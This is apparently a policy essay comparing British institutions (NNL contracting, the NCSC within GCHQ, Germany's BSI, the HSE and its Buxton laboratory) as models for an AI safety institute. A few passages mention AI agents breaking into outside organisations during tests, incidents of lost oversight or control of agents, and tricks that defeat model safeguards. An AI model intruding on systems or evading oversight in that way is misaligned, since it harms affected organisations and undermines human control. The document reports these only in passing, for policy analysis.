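A short contract can provide some of the same benefits with less risk. A consortium of Serco, Battelle and the University of Manchester managed Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory until September 2013, when the government let the contract lapse. The UK government's *Management contract to run the National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL)* credited the consortium with turning the laboratory into "a viable commercial entity". An AI institute could similarly hire a contractor to build its computing systems or set up a recruitment programme, while keeping ownership of the results.

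### What an AI institute should keep in-house

An AI institute will need outside help, because companies and universities employ specialists it cannot afford to keep. It can safely contract out a task if its own staff could recognise a bad result and it could move the work elsewhere. The National Audit Office called a buyer with such knowledge an "intelligent customer". The defence ministry could not move the work done at its test ranges elsewhere, and Britain's building department could not recognise bad results. The table applies both conditions to an evaluation of an AI model.

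| Part of the evaluation | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the danger to test for and the result that would cause concern | Institute | Whoever sets the question can avoid an unwelcome answer |
| Recording the model version, its safeguards, and the tools and time allowed | Institute | BRE's report omitted the boards that helped Celotex's wall to pass |
| Writing test questions | Contractor, with some written and kept secret by the institute | Outside specialists know more, but may also work for developers |
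| Running the tests | Contractor | Several companies can do it, and the institute can repeat a sample |
| Reading the raw records and repeating a sample | Institute | The contractor cannot be the only check on its own work |
| Advising ministers | Institute | Ministers need an adviser who does not depend on the developer for income |

Repeating even a small sample can catch careless work. If a contractor scores 10% of the tasks wrongly and the institute reruns 30 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a wrong score, which is less certain when a model's answers vary between runs. Rerunning tasks also won't show that the contractor tested the wrong thing. A second laboratory that rebuilt Celotex's wall with the hidden boards would probably have passed it too, so the institute has to control the test conditions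 as well as check the scores.

Payment should go through the institute even if developers bear the cost. A developer that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, submit an older version of its model for testing and decide whether to publish the results. The developer has much less influence if the institute assigns the evaluator and owns the results. It will still have some if the evaluator also sells it other services, as Scale AI and similar firms may. The institute should therefore ask evaluators to disclose their income from developers, and should not let an evaluator test the models of a developer it depends on heavily for income.

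The institute's own staff also need to run some complete evaluations every year, including ones that a contractor could do more cheaply. Testing methods change quickly, and staff who only manage contracts will soon be unable to tell whether a contractor's method is out of date.

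## Building a public technical authority inside an intelligence agency

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has staff who can judge technical evidence for themselves, which Britain's building department lacked before the Grenfell fire. Most of them came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that houses the centre. The NCSC often bases its advice to companies and the public on evidence that they cannot see.

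### Why the NCSC is part of GCHQ

GCHQ has always protected the government's own communications as well as intercepting foreign ones, and its information security arm, CESG, did the protective work. By 2015 three other bodies also dealt with cyber security. CERT-UK in the Cabinet Office handled incidents, the Centre for Cyber Assessment briefed ministers on threats, and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) advised power companies and similar firms. A company under attack could not easily tell which one to call. In November 2015 the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would absorb CESG, CERT-UK and the Centre for Cyber Assessment, and take over CPNI's cyber work.

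Ministers put the new centre inside GCHQ rather than a civilian department. Osborne argued that Britain could not duplicate GCHQ's depth of expertise elsewhere. Its codebreakers know how attackers work because they attack foreign networks themselves, and specialists can move between attack and defence. To make the centre easier to approach, the government gave it an office in central London, far from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham. Under a scheme called Industry 100, companies also lend it staff part-time and keep paying them.

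The NCSC was not created by an act of Parliament and relies on the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows GCHQ to intercept communications and to advise on protecting information. At first GCHQ could advise only the government, the armed forces and organisations chosen under the Prime Minister's rules. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 let it advise anyone, including the general public. The NCSC can therefore advise any company but cannot make one follow its advice, and a government could move or break up the centre without asking Parliament.

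### Turning secret intelligence into advice

Suppose GCHQ intercepts a message showing that a foreign hacking group is breaking into a certain make of router. If the NCSC published the message, the group would change how it communicates. Analysts therefore look for traces of the attack that a defender could have found independently, such as the addresses of the group's servers or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The NCSC publishes those traces with instructions for blocking the attack, often jointly with allied agencies, and leaves out how it learned of them.

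The NCSC's forecasts use fixed terms for probability. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. On the scale shared by British intelligence analysts, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more, so readers can later check how often such judgements came true. AI institutes could adopt the same scale.

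The Early Warning service uses secret sources more directly. An organisation registers its internet addresses, and the NCSC compares them with data on attacks, including some feeds that companies cannot buy. In the latest year it matched more than 50 million events and enrolment rose by 52%, according to the trade association techUK's summary, *NCSC Annual Review*. It also alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected break-ins. Unlike with a threat forecast, the recipient doesn't have to trust the source, because it can check the machine in question.

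### What companies get from the NCSC

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, supported the victims in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it supported 429 victims and classed 204 attacks as nationally significant, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The fall is weak evidence that Britain became safer, since the figures depend on what victims report and how the NCSC grades the attacks. But victims reported more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 alone than in the previous six months combined, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

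When an attack is serious, NCSC staff help the victim find out how the intruders got in, and they warn other likely targets. Commercial firms usually rebuild the affected systems, and the NCSC publishes a list of the firms it has assessed.

Other services run with little human effort. Netcraft, a British company, searches for fake websites on the NCSC's behalf and asks the firms hosting them to take them down. Neither organisation can order a removal, but most hosts comply because fraud breaches their own terms. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) reports 1.2 million takedowns over the past year, with more than half of phishing addresses removed within an hour, though the company has an interest in these figures. Share and Defend passes lists of malicious sites to internet providers, which block them. It stopped nearly one billion attempts to reach them in less than a year,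 according to an announcement reproduced in the Painting and Decorating Association's *Almost 1 billion attempts to access malicious sites blocked*. One infected computer can make thousands of attempts, so the number of people protected is far smaller.

The NCSC's work on email has clearer results. It pressed public bodies to adopt DMARC, a standard that lets the owner of a web domain tell other mail servers to reject messages that falsely claim to come from it. The tax authority, HMRC, was the 16th most imitated brand in phishing worldwide in 2016 and had dropped to 126th by the end of 2018. The takedowns also contributed to this fall. The NCSC later announced that it would close Mail Check, its tool for setting up DMARC, by March 2026 because companies now sell alternatives. Since 2024 its policy has been to build only what the market cannot supply, and to hand over most successful new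 services within three years. An AI institute could apply this rule to its own testing software, which would free its engineers for tests that nobody else can run.

Cyber Essentials, a certificate that predates the NCSC, covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over user accounts and defences against malware. A company answers a questionnaire that an outside assessor checks, and a stricter version adds a technical audit. Some government contracts require the certificate. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* that certification bodies issued a record 61,430 certificates in the latest reported year. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so the scheme reaches at most about 4% of them.

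According to the NCSC (2024), certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so the certificate probably explains only part of the gap. In November 2026 the government began paying 75% of the cost for small and medium-sized firms, according to techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026). After 12 years of free advice about the scheme, most firms still stayed away because of the price and because certification was not mandatory.

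The NCSC also assesses security testers. Once a company's staff have passed examinations, a scheme called CHECK approves it to attack public bodies' systems with permission and report the weaknesses. The NCSC plans a similar scheme for firms that imitate a particular attacker over weeks or months. Approving testers lets a small central staff set the standard for a large private industry. AISI could approve AI evaluators in the same way, provided it kept repeating a sample of their work.

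### Deciding whether to disclose a software flaw

GCHQ sometimes discovers a flaw in widely used software that nobody else knows about. It can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use it to spy on foreign targets. In November 2018 GCHQ published its procedure for choosing, which starts from the assumption that it will disclose:

1. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers the flaw.
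2. If the panel cannot agree, the case goes to a GCHQ board that can include officials from other departments. Its chair usually comes from the NCSC.
3. A committee under the NCSC's chief executive oversees the process. In exceptional cases the decision can go up to the director of GCHQ and the Foreign Secretary.
4. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year.

The experts consider whether anyone could fix the flaw or limit its damage, how much the intelligence is worth and whether GCHQ could get it another way, and how much harm Britain would suffer if someone else found the flaw. Some flaws fall outside the process, including those in software its maker no longer supports and those an ally has already considered and shared.

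Two Windows flaws show why it matters whether an intelligence agency reports the flaws it finds. America's NSA kept one for its own use, and in 2017 hackers leaked the tool that exploited it. The WannaCry malware then used the flaw to spread around the world and disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England. In 2019 the NCSC reported a similarly dangerous flaw, later named BlueKeep, to Microsoft, which released a fix before anyone was known to have exploited it.

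A judge-led watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the process, but GCHQ doesn't publish how many flaws it keeps, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the process favours disclosure. The number of decisions may also grow. An NCSC project that uses frontier AI models to search government code found hundreds of potential weaknesses in its pilot, according to techUK's summary. The same methods could find thousands of flaws in commercial products, and expert panels would struggle to weigh them one at a time.

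### Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei was the hardest test of the NCSC's authority. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, signed a contract for Huawei equipment in 2005. Officials had known of Huawei's interest for two years but did not tell ministers until 2006. At the time, nobody could rule out that the Chinese government might use the equipment to spy or shut down networks.

In 2010 Huawei agreed to open an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers would take its products apart. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the engineers, who were British and held high security clearances. In 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee criticised this arrangement, and in 2014 the government set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and telecoms operators and government departments had seats. Ernst & Young audited the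 centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year, and the board published an annual report.

Until 2017 the board reported that the centre had managed the risks to national security. In July 2018 it said that it could give only "limited assurance", partly because the engineers could not show that the source code they had reviewed matched the software operators were using. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary file that runs on the equipment. The engineers could not reproduce Huawei's binaries from the source code they had received.

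The March 2019 report was harsher. In one product for mobile base stations, engineers found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some old enough to have publicly known flaws. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion to improve its engineering, but the board had seen nothing that gave it confidence in the plan. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering, which any hostile country could exploit, rather than on the Chinese state.

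The government had to decide whether Huawei could supply Britain's new 5G mobile networks. In January 2020 the NCSC advised that the risk could be managed by limiting "high-risk vendors". It recommended keeping them out of the sensitive core of a network and away from places such as nuclear sites, and capping their share of the equipment that connects phones to the network at 35%. A total ban would have carried its own risk by leaving operators dependent on two large suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson. Ministers accepted the advice, although the United States was pressing its allies for a ban.

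That May the US government barred chipmakers that used American technology from making Huawei's designs without a licence. The NCSC reconsidered and concluded that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar chips that the evaluation centre could not properly assess. On 14 July the UK government reversed its policy, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and requiring them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

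People disagree about whether the advice changed because of the facts or the politics. The sanctions damaged Huawei's supply chain, and the NCSC published its reasoning on the same day. But 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March, and American pressure had continued. Vince Cable, a former business secretary, later said that Britain banned Huawei because the Americans told it to, though he had left government in 2015 and had not seen the 2020 advice. On the published record, the technical argument was enough to justify the reversal, but ministers also had strong reasons to welcome it.

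The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 then turned the advice into law. Ministers can order operators to limit or remove equipment from a named supplier, and in 2022 they did so for Huawei. The communications regulator, Ofcom, checks whether operators meet the act's security duties and can fine them up to 10% of turnover. The NCSC gives ministers and Ofcom technical advice but does not impose penalties.

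An AI institute can take two lessons from the evaluation centre. First, it needs some way to confirm that the version it tested is the one on sale, because Huawei's binary problem exists in AI too. Second, good testing did not fix the products. The engineers reported serious defects two years running, but operators kept using the equipment and Huawei's improvement plan remained unconvincing. The problem ended only when the government restricted purchases.

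### Advising without regulating

The NCSC chose not to become a regulator because it needs victims to call quickly and tell it everything. A company that expects a fine will consult its lawyers before calling, and in a cyber attack the first hours matter most. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies for losing personal data, so the NCSC has agreed with the office that it will not pass on what a victim has said without the victim's consent. Under a 2023 agreement, the commissioner will also consider reducing penalties for companies that engage with the NCSC. AISI depends on similar candour from AI developers.

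Regulators still use the NCSC's work. Since 2018 Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations have required operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Each sector's regulator enforces these rules but would struggle to hire enough security experts, so the NCSC wrote a common Cyber Assessment Framework for them all.

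The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework has four objectives: managing risk, protecting systems, detecting attacks and limiting the damage. These are divided into 14 principles and about 40 outcomes, and for most outcomes an assessor records "achieved", "partially achieved" or "not achieved". The regulator, not the NCSC, decides which outcomes each company must reach, so an airport and a small water company can use the same framework but have different requirements. AISI could write a similar framework for the regulators that oversee AI in medicine, finance or transport, without having to enforce it.

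Voluntary reporting has left large gaps, however. Ministers believe victims never report many serious ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. In December 2026 they announced plans to require medium and large companies to report these attacks and to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Only just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported a ransomware attack through a national fraud reporting service in the past year. The government has concluded that confidentiality encourages some victims to come forward, but too few to show how large the problem is.

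### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations. It would extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, and raise the penalties. These reports would go to both the regulator and the NCSC, which already receives voluntary ones. The NCSC will have to keep the two kinds apart for companies to keep confiding in it.

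AI entered the bill late, after a summer when AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside organisations during tests. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers in the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The government rejected a "kill switch" amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports the government's argument that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop others from building or misusing them.

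On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would consider how organisations might report serious AI incidents and near misses. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI incidents happen. The details would come in later regulations, after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government also proposed to limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

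Critics disagreed about the scope of the resulting clause. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies worldwide. Miller, who heads a firm that monitors AI agents, thought it too narrow. The clause lets the government gather information about incidents that follow a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and Miller's opinion piece, *Cyber security*, pointed out that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. The clause also leaves near-miss reporting voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

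The regulations will settle much of this disagreement, because the clause lets ministers write them broadly or narrowly. MPs debated the Lords' changes in late November, and the bill had still not become law at the start of December. Its AI provisions concern what happens after an incident, so they would not give AISI a right to test a model before release.

### Secrecy, hacking and public trust

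The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, so outsiders cannot demand the records behind a piece of advice the way they eventually could with NIST's flawed random-number generator. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can question the agency in private. Secrecy hardly matters for much of the NCSC's work, since any expert can judge whether a password rule makes sense. It matters more when the advice is a judgement about a country or a company. The Huawei board dealt with this by publishing detailed technical findings.

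A second objection is that GCHQ gains when systems are insecure. It hacks foreign targets and runs the National Cyber Force jointly with the Ministry of Defence. Before the NCSC existed, CESG promoted MIKEY-SAKKE, a way of encrypting phone calls that gives the network's operator a master key. In 2016 Steven Murdoch of University College London pointed out that anyone with that key could decrypt every call. GCHQ replied that some employers need to be able to check their staff's calls.

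The conflict between GCHQ's intelligence work and its security advice continued after the NCSC was created. In 2018 Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, and a GCHQ colleague suggested that messaging companies could secretly add a government agent to an encrypted chat. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of other organisations and experts signed a protest letter in 2019. In March 2025 the security researcher Alec Muffett noticed that the NCSC had removed advice telling lawyers and others at high risk to turn on Apple's strongest encryption for stored data. Weeks earlier, Apple had withdrawn that feature in Britain after the Home Office secretly ordered it to provide access. The NCSC's advice on encryption therefore deserves more suspicion than its advice on software updates, because GCHQ has less to lose when people update their software.

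Companies still report attacks to the NCSC and take its warnings, and they value it partly for its closeness to intelligence. Its limited influence seems to come more from its lack of powers than from distrust. Commenting on its 2025 review in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, Jarnecki (2025) saw wider uncertainty about whether British strategy was changing things fast enough.

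### Germany's civilian alternative

Germany separated information security from foreign intelligence. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the foreign intelligence service's code office and became a separate agency under the Interior Ministry in 1991.

| | NCSC | BSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | GCHQ, which answers to the Foreign Secretary | Interior Ministry |
| Power over companies | None | Can inspect, order changes and issue fines |
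| Secret intelligence | Direct access through GCHQ | Depends on other agencies |
| Freedom of information law | Exempt | Covered, with exceptions |

The BSI's openness lets journalists examine its decisions. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it warned Germans against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk and *Der Spiegel* then used the freedom of information law to obtain internal documents, which suggested that political considerations had heavily influenced the decision. British journalists could not have obtained such documents from the NCSC this way.

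Although the BSI is a civilian agency, it has been drawn into hacking and politics. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published documents showing that the BSI had helped the federal police develop software for spying on suspects' computers. The Interior Ministry oversees both the BSI and the federal police, so the conflict of interest lay within one ministry. In October 2022 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television programme linked him to an association with alleged Russian contacts. The ministry later found no breach of duty.

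Since December 2025 a German law has put the BSI in charge of supervising about 29,500 organisations, many times more than before. It now receives reports from companies that it can also fine. It is too early to tell whether German companies will report less, or call in lawyers before they do, but either change would support the NCSC's reason for staying out of regulation.

### What AISI has borrowed

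*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, borrows the NCSC's terms in calling AISI a "technical authority on AI safety". AISI's links with GCHQ began with its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose advisory board included GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. GCHQ, the NCSC and AISI are all partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024. People with security clearances can move between these bodies and discuss secret results, which helps them test whether a model could assist a real attack.

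AISI has also adapted the NCSC's way of handling software flaws. In 2025 the two bodies set out how AI developers could invite outsiders to report ways of getting round a model's safeguards, as software companies already do for security holes. A programmer can often fix a security hole by repairing one line of code, but a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several models and reappear in another form after a fix. Since October 2026 AISI and the NCSC have been working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which may spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The NCSC has ten years' experience of running an incident room, and AISI knows how the models behave.

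AISI has stayed more open than the NCSC in one respect, because it publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. This lets outsiders examine how AISI tests a model even when it withholds the dangerous questions and answers. Ilott and Leung report that other governments and some leading developers use Inspect.

AISI's closeness to intelligence has not secured its access to models. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign testing bodies from seeing the newest American models, although Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners. By October AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Infosecurity Magazine reported. An institute inside GCHQ would have depended on the same companies and the same foreign government. It would also have found it harder to publish its tools and to hire foreign researchers, many of whom could not get the necessary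 clearance. As a civilian body that shares staff and secrets with GCHQ, AISI gets much of the benefit of being inside the agency. But its own staff have to notice when GCHQ's interests differ from the public's, and say so.

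## Inspecting and enforcing with in-house science at the Health and Safety Executive

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) both advises British employers and enforces the law against them, whereas the NCSC leaves fines to other authorities so that companies will confide in it. The same HSE inspector who advises an employer can stop its work on the spot. HSE's lawyers can prosecute, and its scientists can explain to a court why a tank exploded. HSE is therefore the closest British precedent for an institute that would both test AI models and police their developers.

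### From mill inspectors to general duties

Early laws on child labour in cotton mills relied on local magistrates, some of whom were friends of the mill owners, and had little effect. The Factory Act 1833 created four full-time inspectors for about 3,000 textile mills. They could enter mills and question workers. They could also make rules and punish offenders themselves, until Parliament removed those two powers in 1844.

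Parliament added more inspectorates one industry at a time, for mines, explosives, farms and nuclear sites among others. In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the resulting system. He was a controversial choice because one of the Board's waste tips had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. His committee reported in 1972 that seven inspectorates under five departments were enforcing nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations. It argued that so much detailed law went out of date and led employers to treat safety as the inspector's job.

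The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed most of Robens's advice. HSE opened in January 1975 and took over most of the inspectorates. The act gave every employer a general duty to protect its workers, and anyone else its work might harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Some dangers, such as asbestos, still have detailed regulations. HSE issues codes of practice, and a company on trial must show that it met the law in some other way if it did not follow the relevant code.

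A general duty can cover a danger that nobody listed in advance. In July 2026 HSE issued its first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, a firm that employers pay to check their workers for signs of disease. The provider's staff were untrained and unsupervised, according to Bridges in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*. HSE needed no new law to issue the notice. But a general duty can also leave a small firm unsure what it has to do, even after reading the act.

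### Weighing risk against cost

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the 1974 act, an employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

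HSE set out limits for the risk itself in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk whatever the cost, or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
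| Below 1 in a million | Keep up ordinary precautions |

A risk can be compared with a cost only if both are in pounds. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of one fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output.

Suppose 40 people work beside a machine, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of dying in an accident with it. A guard that lasts ten years would cut that chance to 1 in 20,000 a year.

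- deaths prevented = 40 × (1/5,000 − 1/20,000) × 10 = 0.06
- value of preventing them = 0.06 × £2,264,000 ≈ £136,000

If the guard costs £100,000, the employer must fit it. At £300,000, the cost is about 2.2 times the benefit, and the employer would probably still have to fit it, because the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit to justify refusing. At £2 million, nearly 15 times the benefit, the employer could refuse. HSE has never set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, though its guidance suggests a higher ratio for higher risks. If each worker's risk were 1 in 500, the employer could not use cost as a reason to refuse. The calculation leaves out non-fatal injuries and any discount for future benefits, and HSE advises testing how far the answer depends on uncertain values.

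Most British jobs fall in the middle band. In the year to March 2026, the average worker's risk of a fatal accident was 0.37 in 100,000, or about 1 in 270,000, according to HSE (2026). In farming, forestry and fishing, the most dangerous main sector, it was about 1 in 12,000. On a visit, inspectors ask whether the employer follows established good practice and seldom calculate the risk. They use calculations mostly for complex sites such as chemical plants.

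The European Commission argued that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" limited British employers' responsibility too much, but the European Court of Justice rejected its case in 2007.

### What happens in an inspection

HSE mainly inspects industries with serious hazards or poor records, often without warning. Local authorities inspect many shops and offices, but HSE is the enforcing authority for around 90% of fatal injuries to workers, according to HSE's *Statistical count of in-year work-related deaths*.

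An inspector may enter at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous, and can bring specialists and equipment. The inspector can take photographs and samples, copy records, have a dangerous machine taken apart and order people not to disturb the scene of an accident. Staff must answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them. NIST's building investigators offer witnesses similar protection.

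What follows depends on what the inspector finds:

1. **Advice.** The inspector explains what to improve. For a breach of the law, the employer may receive a notice of contravention, which requires a response but does not go on its formal enforcement record, according to Citation's *Your Health & Safety half-year roundup*.
2. **Improvement notice.** The employer must fix a stated breach by a deadline at least 21 days away.
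3. **Prohibition notice.** The activity must stop, usually at once, because the inspector believes that it risks serious injury. The inspector does not have to show that anyone broke the law.
4. **Prosecution.** HSE takes the employer, or sometimes a manager, to court.

An employer can appeal against a notice to an employment tribunal. The appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal lifts it. Ignoring either kind of notice is a crime that can lead to prison. HSE waits five weeks before publishing a notice, partly to allow for appeals, as it explained when announcing its action against the occupational health provider.

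Nofax Enterprises, a building company from Essex, went through most of these steps. Inspectors served nine notices for one site on Dalston Lane, five of them prohibition notices, and then found failures at its other sites. HSE reported that the company pleaded guilty in March 2025 and had to pay £88,812.68.

In England and Wales, HSE itself decides whether to prosecute, so the people who build a case work for the same body as those who judge whether it is strong enough. In Scotland, HSE has to send its evidence to the public prosecutor, according to its *Enforcement in Great Britain* (2016). The check in England and Wales is weaker. HMCPSI, the body that inspects the Crown Prosecution Service, examined the quality of HSE's casework in *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025).

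The table compares figures from HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) with the latest ones. The latest conviction rate comes from Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), which reports only 250 prosecutions. The other latest figures come from Bridges.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | over 13,200 | 14,997 |
| Improvement and prohibition notices | over 4,400 | over 4,800 |
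| Completed prosecutions | 246 | 265 |
| Conviction rate | 96% | 88% |
| Fines | over £33 million | over £34 million |

At this rate, HSE would need more than 90 years to visit every British business with employees once. Most employers will never meet an inspector, and the system relies on them to manage their own risks, as Robens intended.

HSE's power to punish employers does not seem to stop it from advising them. In the last quarter of 2025/26, 97% of inspected firms that answered a survey thought the inspector had given practical advice, according to HSE (2026). These firms were answering their own regulator, so they may have been reluctant to criticise it. HSE inspectors also depend less on firms' candour than the NCSC does, because they can see hazards such as an unguarded saw for themselves.

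### The laboratory at Buxton

HSE's laboratory grew out of research on mine explosions. In 1913 an explosion at Senghenydd in Wales killed 439 miners in Britain's worst mining disaster. Government researchers wanted to learn how coal dust explodes and how to stop it, and in the 1920s they moved to open moorland near Buxton in Derbyshire, where they could set off large explosions safely. HSE took over the site in the 1970s, ran the laboratory as a separate agency from 1995, and later brought it back into the main organisation.

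The Health and Safety Executive's scientists still run fire and explosion tests. They also examine broken cranes and corroded pipes, test breathing masks, measure dust and noise, and analyse workers' blood and urine for chemicals. An inspector with a suspicious piece of metal can send it to a metallurgist in the same organisation, who can later give evidence in court.

The investigation of the fire at King's Cross underground station in London, which killed 31 people in November 1987, showed how valuable the Buxton site can be. A computer simulation suggested that the flames had lain flat along the floor of a wooden escalator and then burst into the ticket hall, but many experts doubted it. Scientists at Buxton built a one-third-scale escalator, set fire to it and saw the same thing happen. Without the experiment, the inquiry would have had to choose between the simulation and the experts'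 intuition.

Buxton also sells tests, training and research to companies and other governments, which helps pay for equipment that HSE alone would not fully use. This creates a conflict of interest, because HSE may later have to inspect or prosecute a paying customer. Gas network companies, for example, used the site to test whether old pipes would leak if they carried hydrogen. HSE would regulate any conversion of the gas grid, so its laboratory was helping the industry make a case that HSE would then have to judge.

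The Building Research Establishment faced a similar conflict of interest before the Grenfell fire, but Buxton is better protected. It belongs to a public regulator that needs accurate results for its own investigations and would suffer if a court found that its scientists had favoured a customer. HSE's inspectors can also demand evidence that a customer would prefer to leave out. An AI institute that sold evaluations to developers should have the same protections and publish who pays for each evaluation. It should also keep staff who worked on a developer's paid evaluation out of any later investigation of that developer.

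### Deaths at work since 1974

Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974 and, on HSE's provisional count, 126 workers in 2025/26. The true fall was steeper, because counts before 1981 left out the self-employed. Including the self-employed, deaths fell from 495 in 1981 to 217 in 2005/06 and have fallen by another 42% since.

HSE described 126 deaths as the lowest number in any year outside the pandemic. But it first counted 124 for the year before, in *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25*, so it must have later revised that figure upward. Differences of a few deaths mean little. The same page describes the rate of fatal injury as broadly flat for about a decade.

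The decline of heavy industry explains a good deal of the longer-term fall in the death rate. Suppose that 40% of workers have dangerous jobs, with 10 deaths a year per 100,000, and everyone else has safer ones, with 1 death per 100,000. The overall rate is 4.6. If the share in dangerous jobs drops to 15%, the rate falls by about half, to 2.35, although no job has become safer. HSE's statisticians once estimated that changes in the jobs people do accounted for at least half of the fall in the employee death rate over a ten-year period, which is only part of the time since 1974.

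Better evidence on whether inspections work comes from California, where the state regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that injury rates fell by 9.4% more at those workplaces than at similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses. British inspectors work under different law, so the effect may differ in size in Britain.

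Work-related disease kills far more people than accidents at work do. HSE estimates that past exposures at work contribute to 12,000 deaths from lung disease each year, and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in 2024. The factory inspector Lucy Deane warned of the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Inspectors respond quickly to a death on a building site, but they have no accident to investigate when a hazard takes 30 years to kill. Some AI risks, such as a slow loss of human skills, may be similar.

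### Funding and the hourly charge

Government funding for HSE fell from about £231 million in 2009/10 to about £123 million in 2019/20, a cut of more than half after inflation. In 2011 ministers also told HSE to cut its planned inspections by a third, arguing that low-risk businesses faced too much red tape. Funding recovered to £206 million by 2024/25, but by then HSE had taken on chemicals regulation after Brexit and the new Building Safety Regulator. It had 2,986 full-time-equivalent staff, down from roughly 3,700 in 2010.

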